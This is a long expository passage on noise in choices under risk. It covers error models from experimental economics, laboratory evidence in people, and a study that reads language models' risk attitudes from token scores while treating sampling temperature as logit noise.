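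#### Chances of 1% and 99%

In the next example, the chooser values money in proportion to its amount but is unsteady about probabilities. Bhatia and Loomes use a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec, in which a chance p receives the weight

π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

When γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little, and when γ is above 1, the reverse is true. The chooser draws γ from the range 0.5 to 1.5, which averages 1, so on average there is no distortion.

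The first menu offers 10 cents for sure or a 1% chance of $10. At γ = 0.5 the 1% chance has a weight of about 11.7%, which makes the gamble worth $1.17. At γ = 1.5 the gamble is worth almost nothing, but that is only about 10 cents below its expected value. With logit noise of size 1, the chooser takes the gamble about 54% of the time. The second menu offers $9.90 for sure or a 99% chance of $10. This gamble's value can rise at most 10 cents above its expected value but can fall much further below it, to about $9.05 at γ = 0.5. The chooser takes it about 47% of the time. The majority choices are therefore risk seeking for the tiny chance and risk averse for the large one, as prospect theory predicts for someone who distorts probabilities.

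#### The common ratio effect

In the third example, the first menu offers $8 for sure or an 80% chance of $10. The second offers a 25% chance of $8 or a 20% chance of $10, so every chance of winning is a quarter as large. With the utility of $0 set to zero, every expected utility is also a quarter as large, so expected utility ranks the options the same way in both menus. Yet people often choose the sure $8 from the first menu and the 20% chance of $10 from the second. This is the common ratio effect, a form of the paradox Maurice Allais described in 1953, and one of the main reasons economists looked for alternatives to expected utility.

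Response noise alone can produce a weak version of it. If the utility difference falls to a quarter while the noise stays the same, choices move closer to an even split. A logit chooser who takes the safer option 80% of the time on the first menu takes it only 59% of the time on the second. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, therefore reject the usual test of whether the two frequencies are equal. That test wrongly rejects expected utility for a chooser with Fechner noise. It does not do so for a chooser with preference noise alone, because every utility function that such a chooser can draw ranks the safer and riskier options in the same order on both menus. They propose testing whether the majority favours the safer option on both menus or on neither, and prove that expected-utility choosers pass this test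 under several common error models.

Bhatia and Loomes's chooser, which has an unsteady γ as well as response noise, is an exception. The formula gives it about a 48% chance of taking the riskier option on the first menu and just over 50% on the second, but no ordinary experiment could detect so small a reversal. Bhatia and Loomes describe their examples as a kind of existence proof. This one shows that noise can reverse the majority for a chooser who is risk neutral on average, but at these settings noise explains very little of a large common ratio effect.

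### Fitting a model that leaves out preference noise

Researchers usually fit a model to all of a person's choices, which might work better than counting majorities. To test this, Bhatia and Loomes simulated choosers with known parameters on gamble pairs from an earlier study, then tried to recover the parameters from the choices. The choosers had average values of r between 0.5 and 1.5. Some had both kinds of noise, and the others had only response noise.

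The estimates of r were close to the true values when the fitted model included the same kinds of noise as the simulated choosers. When the choosers had both kinds but the model allowed only for response noise, the estimates were too high for choosers with a low r and too low for choosers with a high r. Very risk-averse choosers looked less risk averse than they were, while risk-neutral choosers, and even mildly risk-seeking ones with an r of 1.1 or 1.2, looked risk averse. The error in the $5 example went the other way, making a mildly risk-averse chooser look risk seeking. Because the direction of the bias depends on the menus and on how the researcher analyses the choices, researchers cannot correct for noise by subtracting a fixed amount of risk aversion.

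Bhatia and Loomes then fixed r at 1 and repeated the exercise for γ. The estimates were too low at every true value, so choosers who on average did not distort probabilities appeared to overweight small chances. The biases persisted when they estimated r and γ together.

A difference in noise can also look like a difference in risk attitude. In an example from the paper, a man and a woman each choose between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10. He takes the gamble 53% of the time and she takes it 47% of the time. If he has preference noise and she does not, his average r is about 0.90 and hers about 0.95, so he is more risk averse even though he gambles more often. Comparing two language models by how often they gamble can mislead in the same way, since one model may be more erratic than the other.

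Two ways of questioning the same people can disagree for this reason too. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compares direct choices between two gambles with the values people state for them. The paper assumes that each person has one stable preference and acts on it more than half the time with either method, but that the amount of noise may differ. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer the safer gamble, and act on this 55% of the time when choosing and 95% of the time when stating values. The other 40 prefer the riskier gamble, and act on this 95% of the time when choosing and 55% of the time when stating values. The safer gamble then wins 35% of the direct choices and 75% of the valuations, although nobody's preference has changed. The paper also considers stricter assumptions about how people and their noise vary. Even under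 the strictest, stable preferences are compatible with half of all possible pairs of percentages for the two methods.

### Errors that stay within the range of payoffs

The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy drew a more radical conclusion from such asymmetries. In his 2007 stochastic expected utility theory, people maximise expected utility but make random errors, and these errors account for much of what prospect theory attributes to distorted probabilities. The main restriction is that an error cannot push the perceived value of a gamble outside its range of payoffs. A person may misjudge the value of a 5% chance of $100, but will not value it below $0 or above $100. People therefore value sure amounts without error.

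In a simplified version with a risk-neutral chooser, the perceived value of the 5% chance follows a normal distribution with a mean of $5 and a standard deviation of $10, except that draws below $0 or above $100 are discarded. About 31% of the distribution lies below $0 and almost none lies above $100, so discarding these draws raises the average perceived value from $5 to about $10.09. For a 95% chance the effect is reversed, and the average falls from $95 to about $89.91. At 50% the discarded draws on each side balance, and the average stays at $50.

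These figures resemble the price-list results, but the list does not cause them here. If offered the same choice repeatedly, the chooser would take the 5% chance over a sure $5 about 72% of the time, whereas ordinary Fechner noise would give 50%. In the running menu, with $10 for sure as option A, this chooser would take the long shot about 45% of the time, because the average perceived value is slightly above $10 and the median is about $9. Long shots gain the most because their expected value is so close to the lowest payoff.

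Whether this chooser is really risk neutral depends partly on the definition. Its underlying utility is proportional to money, but it predictably pays too much for long shots. Calling that risk seeking does little harm when the goal is to predict choices. But a researcher who wants to know what the chooser would do after checking the arithmetic needs to distinguish risk seeking from error, because removing the errors would remove the behaviour.

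### When noise does no such harm

Noise need not bias an estimate if the fitted model describes it correctly. In the price list for the 5% chance, the trembles are visible in the bottom rows, because no plausible taste for risk would lead a chooser to prefer a 5% chance of $100 to a sure $97.50 one time in ten. A model with a tremble would assign those choices to ω and, with enough repetitions, would correctly place the value of the gamble between $2.50 and $7.50. Bhatia and Loomes's recoveries succeeded for the same reason, once their model allowed r or γ to vary from one choice to the next.

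Bhatia and Loomes concede that researchers cannot yet identify the type of noise from choice data alone. They recommend estimating a distribution for each parameter instead of a single value, which would at least include preference noise. However, their own tests assumed the fitted noise had the same mathematical form as the simulated noise.

A second safeguard is to arrange the menus so that errors in either direction are equally likely. Andersson, Holm and colleagues illustrate this in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* with two lists of ten choices, each between a safer and a riskier gamble. On the first list, a risk-neutral person should take the safer gamble in the top two rows. If that person picks at random with probability ω on each row, there are eight rows on which to take the safer gamble by mistake and only two on which to miss it, so they take it 2 + 3ω times on average.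 On the second list, a risk-neutral person should switch after row five, so errors in the two halves cancel on average and the expected number of safer choices stays at five.

Centring a list on risk neutrality keeps random errors from making a risk-neutral chooser look risk averse or risk seeking, but the errors still make real risk attitudes look weaker. A risk-averse person who would make seven safe choices on the second list without errors makes 7 − 2ω on average, and so looks closer to risk neutral than they are. Andersson and colleagues recommend using several lists with different switching points and also modelling the errors.

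Another option is to centre a new list on each estimate. For the trembling chooser and the 5% chance of $100, the original list gives $14. A new list of 20 amounts centred on $14 would give about $7, and a third centred on $7 would give about $5.50. Each round removes roughly four fifths of the remaining error, because the error in an estimate is only a fraction ω of the distance between the true value and the middle of the list.

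Balanced menus do not help when the errors are lopsided before the options are compared. Bhatia and Loomes balanced their menus by setting each gamble against its own expected value, but a chooser who was risk neutral on average still favoured the 1% chance and avoided the 99% one. Under Blavatskyy's restriction, the perceived value of a long shot is too high whatever sure amounts it is compared with. Separating these kinds of errors from risk attitude requires a model that includes them.

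## Laboratory experiments: choice noise in people

Experimenters measure choice noise by offering people the same pair of gambles more than once. The 18.4% reversal rate in Loomes and Sugden's experiment is at the low end. The rate was about 25% in Hey and Orme (1994), 27% in Starmer and Sugden (1989), and 32% in Camerer (1989). Someone who chose by tossing a coin would reverse 50% of the time.

If a person takes the preferred option with probability p each time, the chance of a reversal is 2p(1 − p). If every menu is equally difficult, a reversal rate of 18.4% therefore corresponds to taking the preferred option about 90% of the time, and a rate of 32% to about 80%.

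The order of the trials might explain some of this. In *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012), 138 students went through the same menus three times, in a different sequence each time. When they chose between a 25% chance of £40 and a sure £6, 27% took the gamble in the first round and 46% in each of the next two, so at least 26 students must have switched to it between the first two rounds. Because the share then stopped rising, the shift looks like people settling into the task. On most other menus, the shares moved less and in no common direction.

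Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, presented menus in random order over several hundred trials per person, and people still made different choices when a menu was repeated. Random order prevents neighbouring trials from consistently favouring one option, but the previous menu can still influence the next choice, so some of the recorded noise may be carry-over.

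### Which error model fits

In 2002, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden compared error models using the choices from Loomes and Sugden's experiment. The experiment had two samples of 46 people, and each person faced 90 pairwise problems, counting repeats. The researchers combined the random preference, Fechner and tremble models with two theories of the underlying preference, expected utility and rank-dependent theory. Rank-dependent theory replaces probabilities with decision weights that depend on how each payoff ranks among the others.

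The model that fit best combined rank-dependent theory with random preference and a tremble. Participants rarely chose dominated gambles in the same data, which is consistent with this fit and counts against the Fechner model.

As people gained experience, trembles became rarer and choices moved closer to expected utility. Asking each question once, early in the session, will therefore produce more noise and a larger departure from expected utility than letting people practise first.

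### Noise depends on what a gamble is compared with

In the usual Fechner model, every gamble has the same amount of noise. A looser version allows the amount to differ between gambles, but each gamble's noise must stay the same whatever the alternative is. Butler and colleagues tested the looser version, so evidence against it also counts against the usual model.

The idea came from a puzzle called preference reversal. People often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. Butler and Loomes had found in 2007 that when people had to name a sure amount as good as each gamble, they were less sure of their answers about the unlikely prize. When they instead had to name an equally good chance of a still larger prize, they were less sure about the likely one.

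In the new experiment, every student faced a 25% chance of £40. Half also faced a 90% chance of £10, and the other half a 65% chance of £10. The students compared each gamble with four sure amounts and with four chances of winning £60. At the end, the experimenters paid out one randomly selected choice.

People choose a gamble less often as the alternative improves, and this decline is more gradual if the gamble's value is noisier. If the £40 gamble has more noise than the £10 gamble, its share of choices should fall more slowly against both kinds of alternative. The table shows the percentage of choices for each gamble over all three rounds.

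| Gamble | £4 | £6 | £8 | £10 | 10% of £60 | 15% of £60 | 20% of £60 | 25% of £60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of £40 | 57 | 40 | 29 | 17 | 93 | 79 | 38 | 2 |
| 90% chance of £10 | 83 | 62 | 34 | 2 | 82 | 72 | 66 | 59 |
| 65% chance of £10 | 51 | 17 | 7 | 2 | 85 | 72 | 61 | 51 |

When the sure amount rises from £4 to £8, the £40 gamble loses 28 percentage points and the 90% gamble loses 49. When the chance of £60 rises from 10% to 20%, the £40 gamble loses 55 points and the 90% gamble loses only 16. The £40 gamble therefore looks like the noisier one against sure amounts and the less noisy one against chances of £60. No fixed amount of noise per gamble can produce both results. (These comparisons leave out the columns for £10 and for 25% of £60, where the alternative dominates one of the gambles and almost nobody picks the dominated option.)

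Pooled percentages can be misleading when people differ, so Butler and colleagues also compared the two patterns person by person. The slopes changed in the same direction as the pooled data for 101 of the 138 students, and in the opposite direction for 19. Three repetitions are too few to draw an accurate curve for each student, but a split of 101 to 19 is very unlikely to be chance.

Random preference explains the result. Suppose a person's utility is money raised to a power that varies between 0.5 and 1.5. The certainty equivalent then varies from £2.50 to £15.87 for the £40 gamble, but only from £8.10 to £9.32 for the 90% gamble. If the sure amount rises from £4 to £10, it goes from worse than the 90% gamble to better for every power in that range, but it does so against the £40 gamble for only some of them. The 90% gamble has the wider spread when the gambles are compared with chances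 of winning £60. The chance of £60 that the person values equally varies between 14% and 20% for the £40 gamble, and between 6% and 37% for the 90% gamble.

Contextual utility, which scales noise by the range of payoffs on the menu, explains only half of the result. When the gambles are compared with sure amounts, the range is £40 for one gamble and £10 for the other, so the theory predicts more noise for the £40 gamble, as in the data. When they are compared with chances of £60, the range is £60 for both, so the theory predicts equal noise and no reversal of the slopes.

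A later model by Blavatskyy does reproduce the reversal. In this model, the chance of choosing each option is proportional to its advantage over the best gamble that both options dominate. For a chooser whose utility equals money, raising the sure amount from £6 to £8 lowers the predicted share of the 90% gamble from 86% to 69% and the £40 gamble's from 65% to 57%. Raising the chance of £60 from 15% to 20% lowers the 90% gamble's share from 50% to 41% and the £40 gamble's from 57% to 33%. The experiment cannot distinguish this model from random preference, and both need a tremble to allow for dominated choices.

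Someone estimating risk attitudes may get the wrong amount of noise for menus with two gambles if they measure it on menus with sure amounts.

### Noise and cognitive ability

People also differ in how noisy their choices are, which can create a false link between risk attitude and another trait. Several studies had found that people who do better on tests of cognitive ability are less risk averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) suspected that people with lower scores mainly made more random errors. They recruited a large sample from the general Danish population and used some price lists where random errors raise the estimate of risk aversion and others where they lower it.

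On a ten-row list where a risk-neutral person would choose the safer gamble in two rows if they made no errors, trembles at rate ω raise their expected number of safer choices to 2 + 3ω. On a second ten-row list, where they would choose it in eight rows, trembles lower the expected number to 8 − 3ω. A person with ω = 0.1 makes an average of 2.3 safer choices on the first list and 7.7 on the second, while a person with ω = 0.4 makes 3.2 and 6.8. The more erratic person looks more risk averse on the first list and less risk averse on the second, although both are risk neutral.

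If people with lower cognitive ability choose more randomly, ability should correlate negatively with measured risk aversion on lists like the first and positively on lists like the second. Andersson and colleagues found this change of sign and concluded that cognitive ability is related to random decision making rather than to risk preferences. A real link between ability and risk preferences should have the same sign on both lists. Errors could still have hidden a weak link, but the negative correlation on a single list is not evidence of one.

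### Risk aversion from noisy numbers

In these accounts, a person has an attitude to risk, and noise distorts how that attitude shows up in their choices. Khaw and colleagues instead propose that the noise itself produces risk aversion.

Khaw and colleagues start from research on how people judge quantities. When people estimate the number of dots on a screen without counting, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number, so telling 20 dots from 24 is about as hard as telling 100 from 120. A standard explanation is that the brain represents a number by its logarithm plus a random error of constant size. Khaw and colleagues suggest that people use the same kind of representation for quick judgements about money, even when they read the amounts as digits.

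Suppose someone can have an amount C for sure or a chance p of a larger amount X. The mental signal for each amount is normally distributed around its logarithm, with standard deviation η. The person also has a sense of which amounts are usual, and the logarithms of these have standard deviation λ. Because the signal is unreliable, the best estimate lies between the signal and the usual amount. It keeps only a fraction

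β = λ² / (λ² + η²)

of the distance between them. The person wants the highest expected payoff and takes the gamble if p times the estimate of X exceeds the estimate of C. Over many trials, the chance of taking it is

P(gamble) = Φ( (log(X/C) − (1/β) · log(1/p)) / (√2 · η) )

The person takes the gamble half the time when X/C = (1/p)^(1/β). A risk-neutral person without noise would be indifferent at X/C = 1/p. Since β is below 1, the noisy person needs a larger prize and looks risk averse. This happens because shrinking both estimates towards the usual amount makes the prize seem closer to the sure amount than it is.

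More noise makes choices more random and more cautious. With p = 0.58 and λ = 0.35, the fair ratio of prize to sure amount is 1.72. A person with noise η = 0.1 is indifferent at a ratio of 1.80, and one with η = 0.3 at 2.57. If the prize is twice the sure amount, the person with less noise takes the gamble 77% of the time and the person with more noise 28%, although both are trying to maximise expected payoff.

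The noisy-perception model also addresses a puzzle about small bets. If people disliked risk only because extra money matters less the more they have, they should be almost risk neutral about a few cents or dollars, which barely change their wealth. But in an experiment Mosteller and Nogee published in 1951, the prize had to be about 10.7 cents for one participant to accept a five-cent bet at even odds half the time. In the model, the ratio of prize to stake that someone demands doesn't depend on the size of the sums.

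Khaw and colleagues tested whether choices depend only on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, using 20 Columbia students. The sure amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, the chance of winning was always 58%, and the prize was between one and four times the sure amount. Plotted against the ratio, the choice curves for different sure amounts nearly coincided, although the one for $31.40 was flatter. For all but one student, the data favoured a single curve over a separate curve for each sure amount. Holt and Laury's results fit this less well, because people became more risk averse when real payoffs rose into the hundreds of dollars. Khaw and colleagues reply that ordinary diminishing utility may add to the effect of noise at such stakes.

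The model also fitted better than Fechner and logit models in which utility is a power of money. With separate parameters for each student, the data favoured it over the logit model, the next best, by a factor of more than 10²⁶. But the Fechner and logit models add noise to utility differences, which grow with the payoffs, so they cannot produce curves that depend only on the ratio. Someone whose utility really is money raised to the power β, and who makes random errors of the right size in judging the ratio of two expected utilities, would have exactly the formula's choice curve. The good fit is therefore evidence about the form of the noise, but doesn't show that the noise causes the risk aversion.

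### Does noise hide a preference or create one?

The two views predict different effects of reducing noise. If noise only hides a preference, a person's noise and risk attitude are separate characteristics, so reducing the noise should leave the attitude unchanged, or make it look stronger on menus where errors in both directions are equally likely. If noise creates the risk aversion, reducing the noise should move people towards risk neutrality.

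Students whose choices were more random were generally more risk averse, which supports the second view. This pattern is unlikely to come from an unbalanced set of menus, the problem that Andersson and colleagues identified. A risk-neutral chooser would take the sure amount at four of the nine ratios of prize to sure amount and the gamble at the other five, so random picking would have little effect on average. But Khaw and colleagues left one student with irregular choices out of this analysis, and 19 people are a small sample for a claim about individual differences.

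A replication by Garcia and colleagues, which Khaw and colleagues describe, provides better evidence because it measured noise separately. People who were less precise at comparing numbers of dots made more random choices between gambles and were also more risk averse. If noise only hid preferences, there would be no obvious reason for a dot-comparison task to predict risk aversion. This is a correlation, so a third characteristic could affect both precision and risk aversion.

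Experiments that make people's choices noisier are a more direct test. Several have asked people to remember a list of letters or numbers while choosing, and found more risk-averse choices. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne found in 2018 that such a task made choices more random, but the small rise in risk aversion was not statistically significant. Khaw and colleagues object that this study measured risk aversion with the kind of random utility model that fitted their own data worse. The objection is fair, but it means the result depends on the error model, so the memory experiments don't settle whether noise makes people more risk-averse.

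Frydman and Jin found that people's choices became less random when payoffs varied less from trial to trial. Khaw and colleagues explain this by supposing that the brain adjusts its precision to the expected range of payoffs, so that η shrinks in proportion to λ. In that case β stays the same, and so does the ratio at which a person is indifferent. The finding supports noisy perception as a source of randomness, but it cannot show whether that noise produces risk aversion.

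Risk seeking for losses doesn't distinguish the two theories either. Someone who underestimates how much larger one gain is than another will do the same with losses, and will then gamble to avoid a sure loss. Prospect theory predicts the same choice but attributes it to a preference. The theories also overlap on probabilities, because people who perceive chances noisily and shrink them towards a usual value will show the same inverse S-shaped weighting that prospect theory describes. For example, shrinking the log odds by a fifth towards even odds turns a 5% chance into about 8.7%.

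Andersson and colleagues' result limits how much noisy perception can explain. If noisy perception were the main difference between more and less able people, the less able should look more risk averse on both kinds of list. Instead, the relationship between ability and risk aversion changed sign between the lists, which suggests that random picking mattered more in that sample.

The theory also applies only to quick judgements. Khaw and colleagues don't expect anyone to choose $20 over $22 by mistake, because people can compare those numbers exactly. They used a 58% chance and non-round amounts to discourage mental arithmetic, so their experiment cannot show how much risk aversion would remain in people who worked out the expected values.

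## Token scores: sampling temperature as the size of the noise

Experimenters have to infer the form of the noise from people's choices, and several forms often fit. When a language model answers with a single token, the sampling software produces the noise using a public formula. Buchanan and Foster prove that this noise is exactly the noise in the logit model and that its size is the sampling temperature.

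### One sampled token is one logit choice

Imagine that the software picked a token in a different way. It adds a random number ε, multiplied by τ, to every token score and takes the token with the highest total. The random numbers are independent and come from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Token i wins if, for every other token j,

εⱼ < εᵢ + (sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ

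For a given value of εᵢ, the chance that this holds for all the other tokens is a product of Gumbel probabilities, one for each. Averaging that product over all possible values of εᵢ, with t standing for exp(−εᵢ), gives

P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((sⱼ − sᵢ)/τ)

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(sᵢ/τ) gives the softmax formula, so each token has the same probability under both procedures. The similarity between softmax and the logit model is familiar, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) mentions it, but this proof also identifies the random term and shows that τ is its scale.

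To get from scores to preferences, Buchanan and Foster assume that the score of an answer is κ times the utility of the option it names, plus a constant that is the same for every token in that prompt. The constant cancels when two scores are compared. For a choice between a sure amount and a gamble,

P(gamble) = Λ(κ · ΔV/τ)

Here Λ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, and ΔV is the expected utility of the gamble minus the utility of the sure amount. This is the logit model with noise of size τ/κ.

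In the running menu, a risk-neutral model compares $10 for sure with a long-shot gamble worth $5, so ΔV is −$5. If κ is 0.5 per dollar, the gamble's score is 2.5 below that of the sure amount.

| τ | Size of the noise, τ/κ | Chance of taking the long shot | The same with top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 | $2 | 7.6% | 0% |
| 2 | $4 | 22% | 22% |

The model's utilities and scores are the same in all three rows. An experimenter who knew κ but wrongly believed that τ was 1 would interpret the 22% as a utility difference of only $2.50. They would conclude that the model values the gamble at $7.50 and is therefore risk seeking.

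Softmax is equivalent to the logit model for any prompt, including "The capital of France is", so the equivalence is not evidence that a model has utilities. The claim about preferences depends on the assumption that scores rise in proportion to some utility, with the same κ on every menu.

### Truncation removes unlikely choices

The last column of the table shows the effect of a common setting. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines them. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how language models choose numbers, first divides the scores by τ, then cuts by top-k, then cuts by top-p, and finally rescales.

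At τ = 1, the sure $10 (option A) has a probability of 92.4%. With top-p at 0.9, A alone reaches that threshold, so the software discards B and the model never takes the long shot. At τ = 2, A has a probability of only 78%, so both letters remain and the model takes the long shot 22% of the time. The long shot's probability jumps from 0 to 10% as the temperature rises past 1.14.

An experimenter who does not know about the truncation may mistake this for perfect consistency, which the logit model can represent only with an infinite κ. Truncation should distort the estimated risk attitude less, because it treats the two letters alike and so leaves the point of indifference unchanged. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1, which keeps the whole vocabulary, because any truncation would break their equivalence.

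### Estimating risk aversion without knowing the temperature

Buchanan and Foster use menus of two investment portfolios. The prompt gives each portfolio's expected return m and its standard deviation, both in percent. They assume that the utility of a portfolio is

V = m − βR

where R is the average squared return, equal to m² plus the square of the standard deviation. A positive β means risk aversion. In their sample prompt, one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, which makes R equal to 125. The other has 12% and 20%, which makes R equal to 544. A chooser with a β below 7/419, or about 0.017, prefers the riskier portfolio.

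For open-weight models, they record the scores of "A" and "B" once per menu and fit a linear regression to the gap between them:

s(A) − s(B) = a + κ · Δm − κβ · ΔR + residual

Δm and ΔR are the differences between the portfolios in m and R, and a is the advantage an option gets from its place on the menu, which the researchers remove by also presenting the mirrored menu. The slope on Δm is κ, and β is the negative of the slope on ΔR divided by κ. The temperature does not affect these values, because the researchers read the scores before the software divides them by τ.

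For closed models, they count sampled answers and estimate the slopes by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed counts most probable. The chance of choosing A is now

P(A) = Λ( (κ/τ) · Δm − (κβ/τ) · ΔR )

The researchers' reported version adds a constant for an average preference for the label A. Both slopes are proportional to κ/τ, which cancels in their ratio. If κ is 0.4 and β is 0.005, the slopes are 0.4 and −0.002 at τ = 1, and 0.2 and −0.001 at τ = 2. Both pairs give β = 0.005. To recover κ, the researchers have to multiply the first slope by τ, so they need to know the temperature.

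Temperature still affects how precise the estimates are. Sampling the running menu 100 times gives an estimate of its 2.5 score gap with a standard error of about 0.38 at τ = 1 and 0.48 at τ = 2, where the choices are closer to a coin toss. At τ = 0.5, about half of all samples of 100 choices contain no long-shot choice, which makes the estimated gap infinite. For the same reason, menus on which the model is close to indifferent are the most informative. In their appendix, Buchanan and Foster recommend a second round of queries concentrated on such menus, but in the experiment they gave every model the same menus so that the results would be comparable.

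### Twelve models, all risk averse

The June 2026 sample had seven open-weight and five closed models, none of which reasoned before answering. Buchanan and Foster built 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. From the possible pairs, they chose 680 menus for the open-weight models and 400 for the closed ones, each with its mirrored menu. They left out pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, and chose menus on which differences in return and risk did not move together, so that the regression could separate the two slopes. They gave each menu to the closed models 20 times.

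In the table, the noise is τ/κ at τ = 1, in percentage points of return.

| Model | κ | Noise at τ = 1 | β | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.977 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 3.2 | 0.003 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 4.0 | 0.008 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 6.2 | 0.005 | 0.939 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 10.2 | 0.011 | 0.897 |
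| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 26 | 0.009 | 0.886 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 1.0 | 0.004 | 0.886 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.750 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 2.5 | 0.004 | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 2.6 | 0.007 | 0.822 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.425 |

Every model has a positive β. The practical differences between models are large, even though the range of β looks narrow. Qwen 3 (8B), which has the lowest β, values a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% as much as a certain return of 7.1%. Ministral 3, which has the highest, values the same portfolio as much as a certain loss of 1.3%.

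The scale κ varies by a factor of nearly 40, much more than β, and this variation is easily mistaken for a difference in risk attitude. On the sample menu, with the 5% portfolio as the safe option and no position effect, the estimates imply that at τ = 1 Gemma 4 takes the riskier portfolio 99.95% of the time and Llama 3.1 (8B) only 53% of the time. Llama's figure would rise only to 55% if it had Gemma's β and kept its own κ, but to 99% if it had Gemma's κ and kept its own β. Noise therefore accounts for almost all of the difference between the two models on this menu.

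A κ as low as Llama's also implies that the model will often choose a clearly worse portfolio, a drawback economists know from the Fechner model. Buchanan and Foster report that every model gave the better portfolio the higher probability on every menu where one portfolio had both more return and less risk, but that probability may be only slightly above one half. Llama's estimates imply that at τ = 1 it would choose a portfolio with a 10% return and a 25% standard deviation over one with 12% and 20% about 46% of the time.

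Training can widen the gaps between scores, so a high κ does not necessarily indicate strong preferences. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced Gemma 4 31B to begin its answers to mathematics problems with each of its 20 most probable first tokens. In the version without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the share of correct answers fell from 70% with the most probable token to 55% with the twentieth. After instruction tuning, the model put nearly all its probability on one token, although answers that began with the others were almost as likely to be correct. This does not settle what κ means in portfolio choices, because mathematics problems are not gambles, but the same model has the highest κ in the table.

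#### Recovering a known risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also tested their regression on a model with a known risk attitude. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) further until its score gaps followed their utility formula with a chosen β. On menus the model had not seen in training, they estimated β at 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045 and at 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. Neither target lies within the 95% confidence interval implied by their standard errors, although they write that both do. Still, the first estimate is off by only about 1%, and the second is very close to risk neutrality in absolute terms.

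They also trained three otherwise identical models with a β of 0.0001 and scales of 1, 2 and 4. The estimated scales were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. Training can thus change a model's risk attitude and its decisiveness separately, and the regression can estimate each one. These results cannot show that the formula suits models whose preferences weren't trained to follow it.

### What the residuals mean

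In a regression on human choices, part of the residual is random error. An open-weight model produces the same scores for the same prompt, so repeating the query would produce the same residual. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the residuals as specification error, meaning that the scores depart from the assumed utility formula or from a constant κ. The R² of 0.886 to 0.977 for the open-weight models suggests that these departures are small. For the closed models, the corresponding figure also reflects sampling noise, so the 0.425 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet could result from a poorly fitting formula or from variable choices.

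The good fit depends partly on the choice of menus. When Buchanan and Foster drew menus at random from the same grid, R² fell to between 0.48 and 0.71. Some drop is expected, because their selected menus contain larger differences in return and risk, which leave more variation for the formula to explain. But κ was also higher on the random menus for all seven open-weight models, by 7% to 47%, while β changed by no more than about 12%.

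If scores grow less than proportionally with utility, κ should be higher on menus with smaller differences. Contextual utility, in which noise grows with the range of payoffs on offer, predicts something similar. A badly fitting quadratic formula could also produce this pattern. The comparison therefore can't identify the cause, but it counts against a single κ for all menus.

The quadratic utility peaks at a return of 1/(2β), beyond which more money lowers utility. For Ministral 3 the peak is at 44%, which a portfolio with a standard deviation of 55% would often exceed. The models saw only averages and standard deviations, so the formula may still summarise their choices among these portfolios, but it should not be extended to long-shot gambles such as a 5% chance of $100.

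Changing the wording of the prompt moves β more than changing the menus does. Buchanan and Foster tried a compact version of the prompt and one with neutral synonyms. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, while Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with both versions. Llama 3.1 (8B) went from 0.0091 to 0.0058 with the synonyms and to 0.0002, which is practically risk neutral, with the compact version. The small standard errors in the original results apply to only one wording.

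This variation resembles preference noise, in which the utility function changes from one choice to the next. Sampling from a fixed prompt adds only response noise. An experiment that mixes several wordings would contain both, and Bhatia and Loomes showed that this combination can make even the majority choice misleading.

Changing the menu can have a similar effect. Other tokens do not affect the odds between A and B within one prompt, but adding an option C changes the prompt, so the model computes new scores for A and B. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk. Their index of how stable the odds are, which equals 1 when the odds do not change, ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.12 for Gemma 4. If the shift were the same on every menu, 0.12 would correspond to a change of about 2.7 in the score gap, equivalent to nearly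 two percentage points of return for Gemma.

### Reading probabilities instead of counting choices

When the probabilities of the answer tokens are available, you don't need to estimate them by repeated sampling. For the running menu at τ = 1, one reading gives the long shot's probability, 7.6%, exactly. Estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence would take about 2,700 sampled answers.

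The advantage is less obvious when the model writes a few words before naming its choice, because those words differ between runs. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, handle this by finding the pivot token, the first token that settles the choice, and rescaling the options' probabilities at that point to add up to one. They call the result the model's belief, though it is a choice probability, not a credence.

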